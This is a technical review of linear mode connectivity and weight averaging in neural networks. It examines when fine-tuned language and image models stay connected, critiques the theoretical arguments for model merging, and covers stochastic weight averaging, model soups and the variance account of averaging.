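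Weak additivity holds exactly only if, for every input, each unit is active in both networks or inactive in both. If a unit receives 3 in one network and 1 in the other, the averaged input of 2 gives the average of the two outputs. If it receives 3 and −1, the averaged input gives 1, but the two outputs are 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Networks that come close to meeting this condition activate largely the same units on the same inputs, which is some evidence of a shared internal structure. Their mechanisms can still differ, because the strength of the activations can differ.

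The linear feature equation describes the interpolated network in terms of the two endpoint networks, which can still differ. The shape-and-background example satisfies this equation exactly, even though its endpoint networks use different properties of the input.

Two networks can be joined by a low-error line even when their features don't mix linearly along it. In the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues averaged without reordering, the merged network's features at layer ℓ combine the two networks' features with weights (1−α)^ℓ and α^ℓ. At the midpoint these weights are equal, so the merged features still point in the direction of the average. A quarter of the way along the line, linear mixing would give a ratio of 3 to 1 at every layer. The actual ratio at layer eight is 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1, so the merged network is almost a copy of the nearer one.

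### Linear features in fine-tuned language models

Zhou, Yang and colleagues worked only with image classifiers. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to models tuned from one checkpoint for different tasks, including image transformers and the text model T5. The averaged model's features were again close to the average of the two tuned models' features, this time without a scaling factor.

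Two models fine-tuned on different tasks often fail the usual test of linear mode connectivity, because a model tuned for one task has a higher loss on the other. Features can therefore be linear along the path between two models even when the loss is not flat. In small image classifiers, longer pretraining made the features more linear, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

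In a replication on a more recent language model, Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, for six tasks with rank-16 LoRA and compared all 15 pairs. Cosine similarities between the merged model's features and the interpolated ones were 0.93 to 0.98. These were too uniformly high to explain why one pair of tasks interfered about twice as much as another.

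Zhu also studied collapsed merges on this model and on Qwen2.5-7B. If features were perfectly linear, a merge that adds two task vectors to the base model would have the base model's features plus the change that each task vector causes alone. Zhu replaced the merged model's internal states with this sum, but the lost abilities did not return. Zhu attributes the collapse to these individual changes, which remain when the interaction between them is removed. A merged model can therefore have perfectly linear features and still fail at its parents' tasks.

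## When fine-tuned language models stay linearly connected

Language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint often stay linearly connected. This depends on the kind of further training, how far it moves the weights, the model's size and which part of the network changes. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) were among the first to test these conditions, in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained pairs of copies of T5-base, a text model with about 220 million weights, and scored 24 evenly spaced models on the line between each pair. They also tested adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a model whose own weights stay fixed.

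| What differed between the copies | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | No drop in performance | Slight drop near the midpoint |
| Random starting values | Little or no drop | Large drop |
| Training examples (two separate halves of MNLI) | No drop | No drop |

In full fine-tuning, the copies started from the same pretrained weights with different random noise added. Adapters have no pretrained values, so the two copies started with unrelated random adapter weights, and only the adapters were trained. A Bézier curve trained by Garipov's method still connected the two copies without a significant drop in performance.

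When copies of a model were tuned on different data sets for the same task, accuracy did not dip on the line between them. From a model tuned on MNLI to one tuned on ANLI, a harder data set for the same task, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily while accuracy on ANLI rose. Along this line, the models first began to get the difficult MNLI examples wrong and the easy ANLI examples right. When two models were tuned on unrelated tasks, each scored no better than guessing on the other's task.

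Qin and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned two copies from each of several checkpoints. After 6,250 pretraining steps, about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, performance did not drop along the straight line between fully fine-tuned copies.

These results look more favorable than those of Juneja and colleagues, whose BERT classifiers for MNLI fell into two groups with barriers between them, but Qin's group averaged only three runs per setting. If one pair in five had a barrier, as in Juneja's models, a sample of three pairs would contain no barriers about half the time.

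### Post-training and continued pretraining

Wang compared released language models with the base models they came from. For every weight matrix or vector in a transformer block, Wang computed the cosine similarity between the two versions and the relative distance

‖W_base − W_tuned‖ / ‖W_base‖,

and averaged each over the block. If training adds a change one tenth as long as the original weights and at right angles to them, the distance is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.995. Two unrelated matrices of equal length would have a cosine near 0 and a distance near 1.41.

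Wang measured eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and all had cosine similarities of at least 0.99. Post-training had changed almost every matrix, but only slightly. Four code and mathematics models made by continued pretraining of Qwen2.5 were much further from their bases, with cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.75.

For some of these models, Wang also measured the loss on Wikipedia text along the line from the tuned model to its base.

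| Tuned model | Further training | Cosine | Relative distance | Largest rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Post-training | above 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Post-training | above 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Post-training | above 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Post-training | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Continued pretraining | 0.70 | 0.36 | 6.73 |
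| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Continued pretraining | 0.53 | 0.47 | 7.75 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B also showed no rise, which makes four models without a barrier. Wang counts each model as a family. There are no loss lines for Gemma.

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when it uses the natural logarithm. Each extra nat divides the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token by e, about 2.72. A rise of 2.68 nats therefore divides that probability by about 15, and a rise of 7.75 nats by about 2,300.

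The rise is measured from the tuned model's loss, so it can occur at the base end of the line. In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss climbs from 3.22 nats at the tuned model to its maximum of 5.91 at the base end. Measured from the endpoint with the higher loss, this line has no barrier.

The base end of these lines is probably not the complete base model. A loss of 5.91 nats is a perplexity of about 370, while the older Pythia-1B networks, of similar size, have a perplexity of about 18 on Wikipedia text. The Qwen results also suggest this. The instruction-tuned, Coder and Math models all have Qwen2.5-1.5B as their base. The line from the instruction-tuned model ends slightly below that model's loss, while Wang describes the line from Coder as rising 6.7 nats on the way to the base. If both lines ended at the same complete network, its loss would be at least 6.7 nats, because Coder's loss cannot be negative,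 and the instruction-tuned model's loss would be slightly higher.

Wang's method may explain this. It interpolates the transformer blocks but apparently keeps the tuned model's output layer and embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. The far end of each line would then be a hybrid of the base model's blocks and the tuned model's outer layers. This hybrid hardly differs from the base after light post-training, but after continued pretraining it may perform much worse than either complete model. The rises of 6.7 and 7.8 nats therefore do not cleanly measure a barrier between two working models.

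Wang's paper also contradicts itself about what it measured. Wang writes in the discussion that the analysis covers closeness in weight space and leaves the loss along the line to future work, but an earlier section reports those losses in detail. The discussion is probably left over from an earlier draft.

A separate experiment in *Task Vector Descent* supports placing the boundary at continued pretraining. The paper reports severe performance barriers between Qwen2.5 base models and their Coder versions, scored on generated code. It reports no pronounced drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when interpolating between SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, and checkpoints from a long supervised fine-tuning run on mathematics problems. Both studies of continued pretraining used the Qwen2.5 family, and Wang acknowledges that the cause could be specific to that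 family.

The amount of continued pretraining probably matters more than what the training is called. Another experiment in *Task Vector Descent* trained GPT-2 (124 million weights) on ten kinds of text, one at a time. After each run of 512 batches on one kind, it kept only a fraction of the change in weights and continued from there. Keeping 60% of each change lowered the loss by 0.463 bits per token on average, compared with 0.386 for keeping all of it. Models partway along the line between the weights before and after further pretraining were therefore useful, but Qwen2.5-Coder's continued pretraining was far longer.

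### Where in the network the loss rises

Wang also moved one transformer block at a time toward its base version while leaving the others tuned. In the four models without a barrier, no single block raised the loss by more than 0.007 nats. In Llama-3.2-1B, 14 of the 16 blocks caused no rise. The first block raised the loss by about 0.15 nats and the last by 2.76, slightly more than moving all the blocks together did.

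The first block reads from the embedding table and the last block feeds the output layer. A hybrid of two models would fit together worst at these two points if the outer layers stay fixed.

When moved alone, 27 of the 28 blocks in Coder-1.5B raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats. Moving just the first block raised it by 9.09 nats, more than the 6.73 from moving all of them together. A single base block is mismatched with Coder's other blocks because they were trained without it, like the weights in the two-weight example. In Math-1.5B, only ten blocks raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats, but the rise along the full line was larger.

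Wang also checked whether post-training had shuffled the hidden units. In one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the feed-forward weights of the base and instruction-tuned models had a cosine similarity of about 1. When Wang randomly reordered the base block's units, which left its function unchanged, the similarity fell to 0.002. Shuffling attention heads in three models had a similar effect. Post-training evidently leaves units and heads in place, which supports the usual practice of skipping permutation alignment for models tuned from the same base.

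Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow test. To save memory, Wang replaced all 32 blocks of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with those of its base model. Loss does not rise along the line from the tuned blocks to the base blocks, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed after the replacement. But accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%.

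### Training methods that start from the same model

Developers can train one model on one set of problems in several ways, and the resulting models may still share a basin. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared six methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All six learned from the same solutions to mathematics problems, written in advance by a stronger model, and all used LoRA on the attention layers:

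- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) imitates every solution.
- RFT imitates only the correct solutions.
- RIFT weights each solution by whether it is correct.
- DFT weights each token by the probability that the model already gives it.
- Offline GRPO compares each solution with the others for the same problem.
- DPO, a form of preference tuning, raises the probability of a correct solution relative to an incorrect one.

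Nikolich and colleagues measured the cosine between the changes in weights, whereas Wang compared whole weight matrices, which consist mostly of the shared base model's weights. Two tuned models can have nearly identical weights even if tuning changed them in unrelated directions. The changes from SFT, RFT and RIFT had cosines of about 0.97 with one another, while DPO's change had a cosine of about 0.06 with each of them.

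Nikolich and colleagues then interpolated between the tuned models and measured the loss on the correct final answer to GSM8K problems, with the answer placed directly after the question. The loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93 between SFT and Offline GRPO, then fell steadily to 2.25 between Offline GRPO and RIFT. They found no barrier involving DFT either, so they place these methods in one basin. On the line from RIFT to DPO, the loss rose sharply in the second half, through 3.82 and 7.06 to 8.64, which they call a barrier.

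The DPO model itself has the highest of these values. It solved 93.5% of GSM8K when it could write out its reasoning, while the other five methods reached 87% to 88%. The loss penalizes a model that tends to write a long solution first, because such a model gives low probability to an answer without one. DPO's solutions were several times as long as SFT's on a harder set of problems.

DPO also moved the weights only about one-thirteenth as far as SFT did, partly because its learning rate was a tenth as large. The line from RIFT to DPO therefore ends close to the original instruction-tuned model, which solved 94.0%. Nikolich and colleagues argue that interpolation destroys the solution even after accounting for length, but they report only the loss along this line. Measuring accuracy at the same points would show whether they are right.

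The weights of two fine-tuned models can change in different directions without a loss barrier between the models. When the researchers ran SFT with two seeds, the two weight changes had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher. They suggest that an online version of GRPO, which learns from the model's own attempts, leaves the shared basin, because its weight change is nearly at right angles to SFT's. The result from the two SFT runs weakens that argument.

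Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a more extreme contrast, again on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They compared online GRPO with evolution strategies, which need no gradients. An evolution strategy repeats these steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Change the model's weights by a weighted sum of the noise, with positive weights for copies that scored above average and negative weights for those below.

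Hoy and colleagues trained one model with evolution strategies and another with GRPO on four tasks in sequence: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes/no reading questions. Accuracy on the first task was similar, at 75.1% for evolution strategies and 74.5% for GRPO. After each task, they interpolated between the two models' weights and measured accuracy at five points, including the ends. Accuracy stayed close to or above the straight line between the two models' accuracies, although the two methods' weight changes were nearly at right angles and the one from evolution strategies was 87 to 107 times as long.

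This is evidence of connectivity in accuracy, but Hoy and colleagues did not measure a loss barrier. They could also have missed a narrow dip in accuracy between test points, because after the first task neighboring points were about 22 apart in weight space, while GRPO's whole change to the weights had a length of 1.00.

The models were connected on the four tasks but had not kept the same abilities. After training on all four, accuracy on MMLU had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

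### Distance, and why fine-tuning is not a random step

Wang's measurements suggest that loss on the line increases with distance from the base, but they do not establish a threshold. Among the post-trained models, the loss was flat at a distance of 0.045 and rose at 0.156. Wang reports no loss line for Llama-3.2-3B, which lies between them at 0.110. Post-training can also move a model further than continued pretraining does. The instruction-tuned version of the first Gemma-2B was 0.610 from its base, compared with 0.36 for Coder-1.5B and 0.47 for Math-1.5B.

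The long but harmless change from evolution strategies shows that direction matters too. Hoy and colleagues explain its length as a random walk. If the noise carries little information about the task, the squared length of the change after T steps is about

η² d T / N,

where η is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies. With η = 0.00075, N = 30, T = 100 and about four billion weights, the length should be about 87. They measured 87.28. After 400 steps, it should be about 173, and they measured 173.00. Almost all of the movement was therefore undirected, and the part that improved the model was too small to show in the length.

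In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model in random directions and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed, like the floor and wall of a basin. In the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion weights, the scores declined smoothly. The flat region appeared and widened as models grew.

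These basins appear in task scores, which count each finished answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored the probabilities the models gave to answers, the landscape was smooth, without a flat floor. This may partly explain why Hoy's accuracies showed no barrier, since a model can become less confident without changing its answer.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction by following the gradient that raises the loss. Even the smallest step they tested destroyed every ability they measured. They then tested directions from supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B:

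- Toward the official version for long inputs, the scores behaved much as they did in random directions.
- Toward a version tuned for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the basin was narrower and its walls steeper.
- Toward a version tuned for ten steps on answers to harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly while the other scores held.

A fine-tuning direction differs from a random one because training selects it for its effect on the loss. Suppose a model's weights can move in a billion directions, but only a thousand of them affect its behavior. A random step spreads its squared length almost evenly across all the directions, so only about a millionth of it lies along those thousand. The gradient is zero in the other directions, so a gradient step of the same length lies entirely along the thousand. Hoy and colleagues saw a milder version of this contrast, with scores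 on untrained tasks falling faster along GRPO's direction than along random ones.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any direction. If a model scores p on average when every weight carries random noise of size σ, then after a change of length D its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their example for Qwen2.5-7B has p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guarantee then falls to one half at D = 0.0038. The random noise itself, spread over about 7.6 billion weights, has a length of about 260. GRPO's change to the smaller Qwen3-4B had a length of 1.00, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues themselves call the guarantee loose.

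The average of two fine-tuned models lies halfway between them, along the difference between their fine-tuning changes. Training selects that direction, so flatness in random directions is weak evidence that the average will work. The same distinction may reconcile two results about pretraining. Chen and colleagues found that the basin widens in random directions as pretraining continues. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning runs less stable, but their result concerns directions that training selects.

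Model size alone does not determine whether the loss stays flat along the line between fine-tuned models. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are similar in size, but the loss rose only for the Llama model. Training length is also a factor for specialist models. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* advises training them past their best validation score when the merging method discards part of each model's weight changes.

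### Models that learn different languages

Merging language-specific models shows how much depends on when the models diverge. Crisostomi searched over merging recipes to combine existing models fine-tuned separately for Italian, English, German and Dutch. The merged model beat all four on the ARC science questions. Accuracy in Dutch rose from 50% to 69%, and even English, the strongest language initially, gained 4%.

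*Grow Up and Merge* (2025) tested merging larger versions of language-specific models. Merging worked better with the larger models than with smaller ones, but a single model trained on all the languages together did better still. Results varied widely with the merging method, so success with one method is not evidence that a plain average would work.

Merging can fail completely when models specialize during pretraining, as it did in *On the Limits of Model Merging for Multilinguality in Pre-Training* (2026) for models each pretrained on a single language.

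## From a low-loss line to a good average: the argument and its premises

Papers on merging often cite mode connectivity to explain why merged language models work. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the March 2026 survey by Song and Zheng, calls it the "central theoretical lens" for explaining when and why merging succeeds. *MERGETUNE* (2026), which presents a method for continuing the fine-tuning of vision-language models, also cites it as the theoretical basis for interpolating between models.

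*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* uses mode connectivity to justify blending an "Instruct" model, which answers quickly, with a "Thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning before answering. The paper reports that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer and concludes that the models are linearly connected. A proof in the appendix presents Neyshabur's findings as a theorem about fine-tuning on possibly different tasks, but Neyshabur's group reported experiments, mainly on pairs of runs with the same data. The proof then assumes that the shared basin is roughly convex. A straight line between two points in a convex basin stays inside it, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

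The cosine is also weak evidence. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are 14% of that length apart. The smallest step that Chen's group tried in the worst direction destroyed every ability they measured.

The paper's accuracy measurements are better evidence. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two pairs of models. In the larger pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is blended with a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen.

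| Share of the Thinking model | Qwen3-4B pair | 7B pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Instruct) | 78.4% | 34.6% |
| 30% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| 50% (plain average) | 85.3% | 57.6% |
| 70% | 89.9% | 66.2% |
| 100% (Thinking) | 88.2% | 67.3% |

No blend scored below both parents, so there is no barrier in accuracy at these points, but the plain average was worse than the Thinking model in both pairs. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard school competition, the average of the 7B pair scored 20%, the same as the quick model, while the Thinking model scored 43%. Only the 70% blend of the smaller pair beat both parents, and it wrote about a quarter less text than the Thinking model.

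The appendix also proves that accuracy never falls as the Thinking model's share grows, if that model is at least as likely as the other to answer each question correctly and each blend's success rate stays close enough to a linear mix of the two models' rates. Under those conditions no blend could be more accurate than the pure Thinking model, which would rule out the one gain in the table.

### What the survey's error bound limits

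Song and Zheng support the general argument with a bound on the loss of the average:

L(θ_avg) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] ≤ (c/8) ‖θ_A − θ_B‖².

Here c is the smoothness constant, an upper bound on how sharply the loss curves in any direction. The survey assumes that the loss has such a bound, that both models come from the same pretrained model, and that the gradient is close to zero at both models. It concludes that the shared starting point matters because it keeps the distance on the right-hand side small.

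Smoothness alone is enough to prove the bound. Let m be the midpoint and d the distance between the models. Each model lies d/2 from m, in opposite directions. Because the curvature never exceeds c, the loss at each model is at least L(m), plus the slope at m times the step, minus (c/2)(d/2)². The slope terms cancel when one averages the two models, which leaves

½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] ≥ L(m) − (c/8)d².

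Rearranging gives the bound. The proof does not use the shared start or the assumption of zero gradients. If both gradients were zero, a sharper argument would replace the 8 with 16.

The bound limits how much averaging can raise the loss, but it gives no reason to expect a good average. In the two-weight example, (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have zero loss, and their average has a loss of 5.06 at x = 1. The squared distance between the two solutions is 18 and the curvature along the line reaches 9, so the bound allows a rise of 20.25, and the average stays well within it despite being useless.

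The same algebra also shows that, with curvature between −c and c, the average's loss cannot be more than (c/8)d² below the mean loss of its parents. Both limits shrink toward zero as the two models move closer together, so merging nearly identical models is safe but can bring little improvement. Song and Zheng list as an open question why the basin of a large language model should be broad and convex enough to hold models tuned for very different tasks.

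### Five steps from connectivity to a better model

Written out in full, the usual argument has five steps:

1. The models are linearly connected.
2. Their average therefore has a low loss.
3. The average is therefore better than its parents.
4. What holds for two models holds for many.
5. What holds for one task holds for several.

The first premise, that a low-loss line connects the models, has to be measured. Light post-training often leaves models connected, while the long continued pretraining tested so far often does not. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* found that barriers between LoRA specialists grew with training length but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the paper's reference length. The paper calls this moderate and credits LoRA's low rank with keeping the specialists in the pretrained basin. If the loss is cross-entropy in nats, a rise of 0.35 increases perplexity by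 about 42%.

Measuring connectivity makes much of the argument unnecessary. Checking whether two models are linearly connected requires testing points on the line between them, and the average is one of those points. Testing the average directly on the tasks that matter shows whether it performs well, and takes less work. Connectivity saves work only if it can be predicted from something easier to check. A shared starting point is the usual candidate, but Juneja's BERT classifiers had one and still fell into two groups with barriers between them.

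The average of two models lies on the line between them, so whether a low-loss line guarantees a low-loss average depends on what "low" means. Under Song and Zheng's definition, the loss on the line may be as high as that of the worse parent, plus a small tolerance. Parents with losses of 0.2 and 2.0 could therefore count as connected even if their average had a loss of 2.0. The inference is sound for models that differ only in their random seed, because their losses are nearly equal and the definition then allows the average to be only slightly worse than either parent.

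### A flat line gives no gain

Suppose the loss is the same at every point on the line between two models. If linear mode connectivity requires only that the loss not rise along the line, these models satisfy it perfectly, yet merging them doesn't lower the loss. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that merging relies on mode connectivity but aims for a lower loss than the endpoints have, which requires a landscape that is close to convex.

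The argument also needs the loss to curve upward along the line. If a model has one weight x and its loss is x², models at 1 and −1 both have a loss of 1, and their average has a loss of 0. More generally, if the loss is quadratic with constant curvature c along the line, the average's loss is below the mean of its parents' losses by exactly (c/8)d². The right-hand side of the survey's bound is the same quantity, but here it is a gain.

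*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* derives the general formula for any number of models in a quadratic bowl. The gain over the parents' mean loss is

½ Σ λ_ℓ Var_ℓ,

where λ_ℓ is the curvature in direction ℓ and Var_ℓ is the variance of the models' positions in that direction. A flat direction has zero curvature and adds nothing, so models that differ only in flat directions gain nothing from averaging.

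This gain can grow just because the parents get worse. If the two models with loss x² are at 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the gain rises from 1 to 4, but the average still has a loss of 0. The paper uses the formula to divide a training set among separately trained copies of a model so that the gain is as large as possible, but a larger gain does not imply a better merged model.

The paper's experiment is more persuasive than its formula. On 136 vision-and-language tasks, the merged version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 57.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for a model trained on all the tasks together. The merged model had a much higher training loss (1.17 against 0.37 after two epochs), so its advantage came from generalizing better to new examples. The formula does not predict this advantage because it compares the merged model only with its parents.

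### Averaging K models in a quadratic bowl

The bowl also shows what averaging many models could achieve at best. Let the loss be ½cx² above its minimum, and let K models sit at x₁, …, x_K. Suppose these deviations are independent, with mean zero and variance v. One model then has an expected excess loss of ½cv. For the average x̄,

E[x̄²] = (1/K²) [Σ E(x_k²) + Σ_{j≠k} E(x_j x_k)] = (1/K²)(Kv + 0) = v/K.

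The cross terms have expectation zero because the deviations are independent and centered on zero. The expected excess loss of the average is therefore ½cv/K, or 1/K of a single model's. With many weights, the same calculation applies to each direction of the bowl, so the total also falls by a factor of K.

Two of the assumptions are easy to break. If all the models share an offset μ from the bottom, the expected excess is

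½c(μ² + v/K),

and no number of models removes the μ² part. Fine-tuning runs that all start from one base and stop short of the bottom on the same side have such an offset.

Averaging may also fail to help when the models differ in quality. If two independent models have expected excess losses e₁ and e₂, their average has an expected excess loss of (e₁ + e₂)/4. This is lower than the better model's only if the worse model's excess loss is less than three times as large. For example, excess losses of 1 and 2 give an average with 0.75, but 1 and 5 give 1.5, which is worse than the better model.

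### Stochastic weight averaging

The clearest case of this effect comes from averaging within a single training run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. In most of their experiments on small photographs, they trained a network normally for about three quarters of the usual time, then kept the learning rate high so that the weights moved around the low-loss region instead of settling. They saved the weights at the end of each epoch in this phase and averaged them. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

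| Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same training time | SWA, 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |

On ImageNet, ten further epochs with SWA raised a pretrained ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97%.

"Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization" also reports training a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from random weights with a fixed, high learning rate for 300 epochs and averaging the weights from epoch 140 onward. Each saved network had an accuracy of about 65%, but the averaged network reached 81.7%, slightly better than ordinary training. Averaging can therefore work without low loss at the endpoints. A bowl-shaped loss predicts roughly this result for many noisy points scattered around a common center.

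Izmailov and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which SGD at a fixed learning rate draws points from a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. In high dimensions, nearly all these points lie at about the same distance from the center, near the surface of a ball. SGD rarely reaches the inside of the ball, but the average of many points lies there.

"Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization" reports that the averaged network often had slightly higher training loss than the ordinary one but better test accuracy. The paper attributes this to a small shift between the training and test landscapes, which makes a point near the center of a low-loss region safer than one near its edge. A loss barrier measured on training data could not have predicted the better test accuracy.

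More recent gains are smaller. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging checkpoints from one run, on top of a learning-rate schedule, gave minimal but consistent improvements on every task it tested.

### Model soups

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, 72 times on ImageNet, each time with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the amount of image alteration. Their "uniform soup" averages the weights of all 72 models. Their "greedy soup" starts with the model that is most accurate on held-out images and tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average does not get worse on those images. The greedy soup kept five models.

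| Model | ImageNet | Five altered test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The altered test sets include sketches and unusual photographs of the same kinds of objects. In a larger experiment, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 fine-tuned ViT-G models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the model that was best on held-out images. On four text-classification tasks with BERT and T5, the greedy soup improved results by 0 to 1.4 points.

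Averaging all the fine-tuned models did worse on ImageNet than picking the best one. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some of the models, mainly those trained with high learning rates, even though every run started from the same initialization. The greedy soup avoids these barriers by testing each added model on held-out data. Its success therefore supports averaging with a held-out test, but does not show that a shared initialization is enough.

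*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that averaging weights across the epochs of one run generally helped, while averaging fine-tuned models that differed in a single training setting gave mixed results.

Wortsman and colleagues state that a convex error curve between two models does not make the soup better than both, because the lowest point may be at one end. They argue instead that an ensemble often beats every member, so a soup that behaves like the ensemble should do the same. They derive an approximation for the difference in loss between the soup and the ensemble. Convexity of the loss along the line favors the soup. Disagreement between the two models favors the ensemble, but matters little when the soup's predictions are confident. The approximation matched their measurements well once they excluded the highest learning rate.

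They also found that averaging helped more when the two models' changes from the pretrained weights were closer to perpendicular. A bowl-shaped loss would produce this effect. Independent deviations in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the midpoint of two perpendicular deviations of equal length has half the squared length of either one.

### The variance account

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned the link to ensembles into a formula. They averaged M models from separate fine-tuning runs with a shared start and moderately different settings. For squared error, the expected error of the averaged model is

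bias² + (1/M) variance + ((M−1)/M) covariance + a term of order Δ²,

averaged over the test examples. Bias is the error that remains in the mean prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much one run's prediction scatters around that mean, and covariance how far two runs scatter together. Δ is the largest distance between any of the models and their average.

If each model has variance 1 and each pair has covariance 0.6, averaging five models gives a variance of 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, and averaging infinitely many would give 0.6. If all the models make the same predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not reduce the variance.

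Connectivity enters only through the last term, which covers the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs. Strictly, the formula requires the models' weights to be close together, but close models make similar predictions, which raises the covariance. In practice, Ramé and colleagues therefore require only that the models be linearly connectable. On this account, connectivity makes weight averaging behave like an ensemble, and the gain comes from disagreement between the models.

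The formula also predicts when averaging fails. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, so errors that all the models share remain. Ramé and colleagues demonstrate this on ColoredMNIST, where averaging did not help. The colors of its handwritten digits predict the label in training but mislead at test time. They also argue that variance grows when test inputs look different from the training data, so averaging should help most in that case. The uniform soup fits this pattern, gaining 3.6 points on the altered test sets and losing 0.4 on ImageNet.

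### Small gains near the ends of the line

If a loss is quadratic along the line between two equally good models, its lowest point is at the midpoint. Kiss and colleagues (November 2026) aligned 50 pairs of independently trained ResNet-20 classifiers by weight matching and measured test accuracy at 25 points on the line between each pair. Accuracy instead rose slightly near each end and then fell toward the midpoint.

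The 0.18-point gain from a nine-to-one mix, described earlier, was for networks 16 times the standard width. It fell to 0.12 points at eight times, 0.05 at four times, and a negligible amount at the standard width, where large barriers remain after alignment. Without alignment, the same mix at 16 times the standard width lost 0.07 points. Moving an equal distance in a random direction changed almost nothing, so the direction toward another trained network matters.

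The mixed network does not seem to acquire the farther parent's knowledge. At 16 times the standard width, it changed the nearer parent's answer on about 120 of 10,000 test images, correcting about 60 mistakes and spoiling about 40 correct answers. The farther parent's top answer matched 41 of the corrections, but an unrelated third network's matched almost as many, 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the farther parent acts as a kind of informed regularizer, which sharpens the nearer parent's decisions.

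Averaging the two networks' outputs gave 95.8% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 95.2% for the best mix of their weights and 94.9% to 95.0% for the parents. These were image classifiers with different random starts, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned language models. For aligned networks, though, the best points on a low-barrier line can be near the ends, and a plain average misses them.

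### From pairs of models to many

The average of a group of models can have high loss even if every pair in the group is linearly connected. For example, three models could sit at the corners of a triangle in a landscape where the loss is low only along the triangle's edges. Each pair is connected by a low-loss line, but the average of all three is the center of the triangle, where the loss is high.

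An explicit loss function makes this exact. Write any point in the plane of the triangle as αA + βB + γC, with α + β + γ = 1, and let

L = (27αβγ)².

On each edge, one of the three coefficients is zero, so the loss is zero. No pair of models has a barrier, and the average of any two has zero loss. At the center, which is the average of all three models, α = β = γ = ⅓ and the loss is 1.

The average of three models A, B and C lies two thirds of the way along the line from C to the midpoint of A and B. Testing the lines between pairs of models doesn't cover any point between the ends of that line. For 72 models there are 2,556 pairs, and the lines between them generally miss the overall average too.

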